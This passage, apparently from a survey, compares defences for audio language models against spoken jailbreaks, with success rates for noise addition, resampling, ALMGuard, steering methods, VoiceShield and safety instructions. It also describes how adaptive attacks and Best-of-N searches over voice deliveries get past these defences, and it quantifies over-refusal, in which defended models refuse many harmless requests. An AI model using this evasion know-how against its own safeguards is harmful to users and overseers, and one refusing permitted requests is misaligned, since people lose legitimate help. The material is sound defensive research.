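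The rebuilt speech also contains the recogniser's mistakes, which are frequent in strong reverberation, and a synthesiser would read them out clearly. Emotional phrases added to the wording, as in StyleBreak, would remain. The choice of standard voice matters too, as Multi-AudioJail showed with mismatched synthesisers.

### SpeechGuard: added noise against optimised noise

Most of the published experiments concern a different threat, noise that an attacker computes from a model's weights. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) at Amazon tested four speech models they had built on Flan-T5 and Mistral, two open text models. Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud. For each recording, the researchers computed a tiny perturbation meant to make the model begin its answer with agreement, and more than 90% of these attacks worked.

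One defence adds white noise to every recording. The attack's perturbation depends on precise values in each audio sample, so random noise of similar or greater strength masks it. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent at three signal-to-noise ratios.

| Model | No defence | 60 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5, pre-trained on transcription | 90.9 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
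| Mistral | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mistral with extra safety training | 93.9 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At 60 decibels the noise has a millionth of the speech's power, and it still stopped most attacks.

An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. When Peri and colleagues included the 24-decibel noise in the calculation, the attack on the second model worked 68.2% of the time. The perturbation was louder, on average 10 decibels below the speech instead of 60. This matters if the attacker has to hide the sound from someone in the room, but matters little if they send the file from their own computer.

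The noise also made the models somewhat less helpful. On 100 harmless questions, the share of helpful answers fell by 7 to 12 percentage points at 30 and 60 decibels. The best model fell from 81% to 69% at 30 decibels. Peri and colleagues describe the loss as minor. They did not publish the figures for 24 decibels.

They did not test the defence on recordings with ordinary edits, but one control experiment is relevant. They added random noise to requests that the models had originally handled safely, tried each request three times, and counted a jailbreak if any attempt got a harmful, relevant answer. Their own models were jailbroken on at most 7.3% of requests. SpeechGPT, a public model from 2023, was jailbroken on 20.3% at 30 decibels and 22.2% at 60.

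So on SpeechGPT, the defence itself seems to work as a jailbreak. Noise a thousand times weaker was just as effective, which suggests the repeated attempts mattered more than the noise. Three attempts with the clean recording would have shown whether this is true.

### Compression, smoothing and resampling

Other studies found the same pattern with other kinds of processing. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tests its optimised attack against MP3 compression, AAC compression and added white noise. All three reduced the attack's success, white noise the most, but it still succeeded more than 20% of the time by one of the paper's measures. Feng and colleagues include codec conversion among the random signal edits in their attack, so the same operation can be used for attack or defence.

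In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared three simple treatments on Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni: adding white noise, replacing each sample with an average of its neighbours, and resampling the audio to 14,000 samples per second and back, which removes everything above 7,000 hertz. Two of the four attacks below use optimised sound. AdvWave, in the version they used, adds about 2.8 seconds of optimised noise after the request, and the attack from *I am bad* (2025) puts one optimised clip before every request. The other two, PAIR and PAP, are text jailbreaks read aloud by a synthesiser.

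The figures are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four models. The last column gives Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on ordinary recordings of people reading audiobooks.

| Treatment | AdvWave | *I am bad* clip | PAIR, spoken | PAP, spoken | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 6.9 |
| White noise | 15.0 | 15.4 | 35.5 | 42.9 | 12.1 |
| Smoothing | 18.4 | 20.5 | 34.1 | 42.8 | 8.7 |
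| Resampling | 21.5 | 11.1 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 7.9 |
| ALMGuard | 4.6 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 |

The three simple treatments made the optimised attacks substantially less effective but had little effect on the spoken text jailbreaks. This is expected, since a little background noise doesn't make persuasive wording less persuasive. White noise worked best against AdvWave but nearly doubled Qwen2-Audio's word errors.

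The averages combine very different results from different models. Adding white noise cut AdvWave's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 86.4% to 3.7%, but on LLaMA-Omni only from 78.1% to 54.8%. When Jin and colleagues recomputed the attack on LLaMA-Omni with each of the three treatments in place, it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every one. It succeeded more often against smoothing than with no defence. They suggest that computing the adversarial noise through the filter made it better able to survive small changes.

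### ALMGuard: a sound that triggers refusals

ALMGuard, Jin and colleagues' own defence, adds one fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every recording. They computed the pattern using the model's weights, as an attacker would, but optimised it to make the model begin a standard refusal. For this they used 50 harmful requests with three kinds of attack applied to them.

A pattern spread over the whole spectrogram worked but ruined the model's hearing, and Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 6.9% to 26.9%. The researchers therefore looked for frequency bands that matter for refusing and not for understanding. For each band $f$ they measured how strongly a small change affects the model's tendency to refuse, $g^s_f$, and how strongly it affects Whisper's transcript, $g^a_f$, and ranked the bands by

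$$s_f = \frac{g^s_f}{g^a_f + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They kept the top 48 of 128 bands, which brought the word error rate down to 8.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni needed all 128 before the defence worked on spoken text jailbreaks, and the quality of its answers on harmless audio tasks fell from 7.3 to 6.0 out of 10.

The abstract's average success rate of 4.6% for advanced attacks on audio models is the figure for AdvWave. Across all six attacks in the paper, the defence cut the average from 41.6% to 14.6%, compared with 25.4% for white noise. When the attacker knew the pattern, the defence lowered AdvWave's success on LLaMA-Omni by only about 12 points, which was still better than any other defence tested. All the results come from single runs.

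None of the six attacks is a plain change of speed, pitch, room or accent. ALMGuard might still help against such changes, because it pushes the model towards refusing regardless of the attack. But it doesn't clean the sound, and its signal, unlike noise removal, may also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound risky. Testing the model on audiobook transcription would hardly reveal that.

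### Noise plus a vote

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs the model ten times, nine times with fresh random noise and once without. It then turns the ten answers into vectors, splits them into two groups by meaning, and returns the most typical answer from the larger group. The method is designed for images and audio, but the paper tests it only on image models attacked with an optimised image. It cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 41.4% to 23.5%. The paper leaves audio benchmarks to later work, so its results don't show whether the method works against spoken requests, optimised or ordinary.

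A majority vote over ten runs is still worth considering for speech, because it would block most recordings that only occasionally draw a harmful answer. If each run had an independent 15% chance of a harmful answer, the average for Hughes and colleagues' successful recordings, at least six of the ten would be harmful about 0.14% of the time, or once in roughly 700 tries. A recording that works 70% of the time would still win the vote about 85% of the time, so an attacker would have to search for the few recordings that reliable. The developer would have to pay for ten answers to every question.

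### Do fragile jailbreaks make cleaning effective?

Hughes and colleagues' successful recordings were so fragile that a small random change by the developer would defeat an attacker who finds one good recording and wants to reuse or share it. The same change may not stop Best-of-N, which makes a new recording for each attempt and needs only one of them to work once.

In the earlier lottery example, one recording in 20 has a 15% chance of working and the rest have none. If the developer adds random noise, some recordings lose that chance and others gain it. Unless the noise also lowers the share of recordings that have a chance, an attacker who tries 500 new recordings for each request still succeeds on about 98% of requests.

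Adding fresh noise to every attempt may even help an attacker who only resends the same recording. The developer's noise makes each repeat a new recording, so 500 repeats succeed on about 98% of requests instead of 5%.

Fixed normalisation works differently because it turns many of the attacker's recordings into the same audio. Levelling the volume would cancel one of Best-of-N's edits, and correcting speed and pitch would cancel two more, leaving only the three kinds of background sound. Best-of-N worked less well with fewer edits, so this should slow the attack.

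Normalisation slows the attack more when it leaves fewer distinct recordings. If only one remained, the attacker in the example could never break more than 5% of requests. With ten, the attacker could eventually break 40%, and with a hundred, 99%. Real normalisers leave far more than a hundred because they preserve small differences in the waveform that can change the model's answer. Transcribing the audio comes closest to reducing the recordings to one, since thousands of versions of a request can produce the same sentence.

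The case for normalisation is stronger against single edits. If machine noise or room reverberation makes a model more likely to answer, removing it should bring back most of the refusals, and the developer doesn't have to block thousands of attempts. This could be tested easily by running the published recordings from Jailbreak-AudioBench through standard cleaning software and comparing the rates with the unedited baseline. *SpeechGuard*, *SmoothGuard* and *ALMGuard* did not run this test, and Feng and colleagues' comparison of ten open models tested a guard model and a written prompt as defences, but not cleaning.

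### What cleaning costs speakers and services

The word error rates above come from recordings of people reading books aloud in English, which is about as easy as speech gets. Normalisation most changes the voices furthest from its target, so children, people who speak slowly after a stroke and people who use an electronic voice aid would get the heaviest processing. A noise remover may treat real whispering as noise, because a whisper has no pitch and resembles hiss. The person whispering may be a caller who can't safely speak up. Average error rates would hardly show these losses, so a developer would have to test such groups separately.

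Other services, such as crisis lines and language tutors, need to hear how someone speaks, and cleaning removes that information. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained models to give children different answers from adults, and a pitch corrector that moved a child's voice to 160 hertz could undo much of that training. In *AOR-Bench*, the background sound makes a request harmless, so removing it would leave the model with only the alarming words.

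A developer could clean a copy of the recording, use the copy to decide whether to refuse, and let the model answer from the original. The model would still hear the user's unaltered voice, but the extra step would require more computing and add some delay. The attacker would also still control the audio the model answers from, so the decision made on the copy would have to be binding.

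## Training on varied speech, guard models and safety instructions

Cleaning a recording can't remove an accent or a frightened tone, so researchers have also tried defences that don't alter the audio. They retrain the model, adjust its internal states while it runs, have a second model judge the request first, or add a written safety instruction. Few researchers have tested these defences on ordinary changes in sound or delivery.

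### Training the model to refuse

If a model refuses a calm request but answers the same words in a panicked voice, developers could add panicked requests to its safety training. The published training defences don't do this. Of the three that Feng and colleagues describe in their survey, one trains on optimised noise, one on artificial internal vectors in place of real audio, and one on clean speech.

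The third comes from the Monash group that measured the effect of a written request for steps. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary safety training on 1,400 spoken questions with safe written answers. The training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of harmful answers from 10% to 34% when spoken questions came with a written request for steps.

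Training the model on only the first word of the answer worked better. The model learned to begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", for harmful questions, and with its usual first word for harmless ones. On Qwen2-Audio this cut harmful answers from 28.1% to 2.6%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.3% to 10.1%. Each harmless training question was a near copy of a harmful one with a few words changed. Training with unrelated harmless questions instead raised that refusal rate to 16.6%.

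Training on varied speech would probably also need to pair harmful requests with harmless ones. If all the whispered requests in the training data are harmful, the model might learn to refuse any whispered request.

Their own method, representation reshaping, trains the internal vector from which the model predicts its first word. They added a written note asking for a refusal to 700 harmful spoken questions, and measured how the resulting vectors differed on average from those of the harmless partners. They kept the parts of this difference that most raised the score of "I", which gives a vector $\Delta$. The training target for each question is then

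$$V_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases} V_0 + \Delta & \text{if the question is harmful} \\ V_0 - \Delta & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

where $V_0$ is the original model's vector. Training moves the model's vectors towards these targets, with a penalty on large changes to its weights. The table gives percentages before and after training. The researchers asked each question five times and counted every answer separately.

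| Model | Harmful answers, speech with written request for steps | Harmful answers, speech alone | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7 → 7.5 | Not supported | 1.1 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1 → 5.9 | 6.2 → 2.4 | 1.3 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0 → 2.1 | 8.6 → 1.7 | 1.7 → 2.2 |

These are large gains for a small rise in refusals. However, Yang and colleagues designed the method for plain harmful questions and warn that audio jailbreaks may still work. They trained on clean synthetic American voices, and the training does not require an echoing or whispered version of a question to produce the same vector as the clean version.

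### Changing internal states at run time

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the model's internal numbers while it answers. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, did this to stop optimised noise. They compared each neuron's activation $A_i$ on a clean recording $x$ with its activation on the attacked recording $x+\delta$, averaged over the $L$ positions in the sequence:

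$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\right|$$

They then patched clean values into the neurons that changed most. Their noise attack had worked on about 79% of 246 AdvBench requests to Qwen2-Audio. Patching 5% of the language model's neurons stopped 96% of the attacks, and patching 20% stopped 99%. The model's score for useful answers stayed at about 6.8 out of 10. Ordinary noise-removal software also stopped 99% of the attacks but lowered that score to 6.3.

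The patching results are probably better than a real service would get, because the researchers copied activations from the original clean recording, which a service would not have. Qwen2-Audio had complied with none of the clean requests, so restoring its clean activations was likely to restore its refusals. The usefulness score comes from a more realistic set-up, in which noise-removal software produced the "clean" version. The method also triples the computing needed for each answer.

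Djanibekov and colleagues tried ordinary random noise, but it got no harmful answers from the undefended models, so there was nothing to defend against. Patching would be hard to apply to a panicked voice because there is no clean recording of the same performance to copy from.

*SARSteer* describes a method that needs no clean version. The researchers added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the written text accompanying 100 harmful spoken questions, and measured the average change $\hat v$ in the model's internal vectors at each layer. Adding $\hat v$ to every answer would also make the model refuse harmless questions. To limit this, they found the 10 main directions $U$ along which 100 harmless questions varied, and removed those from $\hat v$:

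$$v_\perp = (I - UU^{\top})\,\hat v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,v_\perp$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector at a given layer and $h'$ is the adjusted one. On 250 spoken harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 10.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% for Kimi-Audio.

The researchers also report a fall from 48.8% to 18.0% for Qwen2-Audio on 200 prompts from AJailBench. The unrounded starting figure, 48.76%, can't be a share of 200 prompts, so it probably comes from a different sample. They drew the 200 from a set of 1,495, which is the number of unedited prompts in AJailBench, so this test probably measures resistance to jailbreak wording.

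Of the three methods, only SARSteer comes with tests on ordinary variation in the audio. Its appendices cover accent, emotion and emphasis, and separately random noise, to which the researchers describe it as robust.

### Guard models

A guard model judges a request separately from the model that answers it. VoiceShield is a classifier built on Whisper. In Feng and colleagues' tests, any recording it blocked received a fixed refusal and never reached the audio language model. SALMONN-Guard is an audio language model further trained to judge sound and text together. It writes prompts that make the answering model more likely to refuse. OMNIGUARD uses a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors.

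A guard works with any model without retraining it, so a company could add one to a system it doesn't control. An attacker then needs a recording that gets past both the guard and the model's own refusals. But a guard that processes audio has its own encoder, so it may also make errors on voices unlike those it was trained on.

### The May 2026 comparison

Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield and a written safety instruction with the ten open models and five attacks from their May 2026 comparison. The instruction told the models to answer harmless requests normally, including educational, historical and fictional ones, and to briefly refuse requests for operational help with harm. Eight models received it as a system prompt. The two Voxtral models don't accept system prompts, so the researchers put the instruction before the user's input.

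The figures are percentages averaged over the ten models. The last row gives the benign refusal rate, measured on 100 harmless requests in a neutral voice.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Instructions to ignore the rules | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Story | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
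| 20 delivery versions | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 signal versions | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the requests that told the model to ignore its rules and more than half of the stories, but it hardly affected the delivery attack. Feng and colleagues conclude that guards are weak against a search over ways of speaking.

VoiceShield also seems to miss most blunt harmful requests in plain speech. With the guard in place, all ten models declined 87 of the 200 plain requests (100 harmful, 100 harmless), and the guard had blocked 46% of those, or about 40. Voxtral Small refused only 1 harmless request without the guard and 14 with it. If the guard blocked about 14 harmless requests, it caught only about 26 of the 100 harmful ones. If it had blocked the same share of the successful delivery attacks, their success rate would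 have fallen to about 34%, so the varied voices and languages seem to have made the guard worse.

Small differences in these results are unreliable. The delivery attack succeeded slightly more often with VoiceShield than without it on three models, including MOSS-Audio 8B (61% with it, 59% without). A guard that only blocks requests can't make an attack succeed more often, so the results must vary by a percentage point or two between runs.

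The safety instruction lowered the average success rate of every attack, but its effect varied by model. The delivery attack's success rate fell from 55% to 1% on Audio Flamingo 3 but rose from 12% to 22% on MOSS-Audio 4B. Feng and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests that sound risky, which Cheng and colleagues and Roh and colleagues had not done when they tried similar instructions.

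### What the defences cost in refusals

Of every 100 harmful requests, each tried in 20 deliveries, the average model without a defence gives harmful answers to 46. It also refuses 17 of every 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With VoiceShield the counts are 44 and 31, and with the safety instruction they are 10 and 46. The instruction prevents 36 harmful answers but adds 29 refusals of harmless requests, while VoiceShield prevents about 2 and adds 14.

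VoiceShield looks better against stories. It prevents 21 harmful answers and causes the same 14 extra refusals, while the safety instruction prevents 28 harmful answers and causes 29 extra refusals. A developer who worries mainly about elaborate wording might reasonably choose VoiceShield.

The balance also depends on how many users are attackers. If there were ten sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, the safety instruction would cause about 8 extra refusals for each harmful answer it prevented under the delivery attack, and VoiceShield would cause about 80.

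These refusal rates overstate how often the models would refuse everyday questions, because the harmless requests tested sound close to harmful ones. The grading instructions give the example of a story whose main character uses heroin. A test on ordinary questions understates how often models refuse harmless requests like these. *SARSteer* reports that two safety prompts borrowed from image models raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals on a general audio benchmark from 1.2% to less than 3%. On harmless questions worded much like harmful ones, such as how to obtain an official bank statement, refusals rose from 21.6% to 36.0% with one prompt and 63.6% with the other. Those rates are probably somewhat high, because any answer containing phrases such as "avoid" or "It's important to note" counted as a refusal.

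Feng and colleagues measured benign refusals only in a neutral, middle-aged male English voice, so their results don't show whether the defences refuse harmless requests more often when the speaker has an accent or is upset. *AOR-Bench* found that models already refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous, so an added safety instruction could make voice assistants noticeably less useful to some speakers.

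Delay is a smaller concern. VoiceShield took about 0.14 seconds per request, and blocking a request saved time because the main model then didn't write an answer.

### Limits on repeated attempts

All these defences lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker using Best-of-N can compensate by making more attempts. In the earlier lottery example, where 500 new recordings broke about 98% of requests, halving the chance per attempt would only reduce that to about 85%. Limiting the attacker to 10 attempts would reduce it to about 7% without changing the model.

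Real requests are harder to predict, but the published figures also suggest that limiting attempts makes attacks less successful. Extending Hughes and colleagues' curve for typed requests to GPT-4o back to 10 attempts gives a success rate of about 18%, compared with 87% after 7,200. In the May 2026 comparison, an attacker limited to one plain attempt would succeed slightly less often (7.1%) than one with 20 deliveries against the safety instruction (9.8%), and the limit would not cause any more first requests to be refused.

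That comparison makes the limit look more effective than it is, because an attacker with one attempt would use a story, which worked far more often than plain speech. Limits work against attacks that rely on many attempts, so a developer would still need another defense, such as the safety instruction, against effective wording.

Enforcing a limit is also difficult because the service must recognise when different recordings contain the same request. This requires comparing their transcripts or meanings, across languages in the case of the delivery attack. The service must also link attempts from several accounts. A limit doesn't affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

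A strict limit would also penalise people who have to repeat themselves because voice assistants often mishear them. Counting only repeated refusals of similar harmful requests would spare most of them. Monitoring could likewise flag an account after several such refusals instead of blocking each recording separately.

Feng and colleagues did not test this kind of limit. A useful test would run Best-of-N against a service that groups refused requests by meaning and counts them. It would measure how many requests the attack succeeds on and how many honest users who repeat themselves get blocked.
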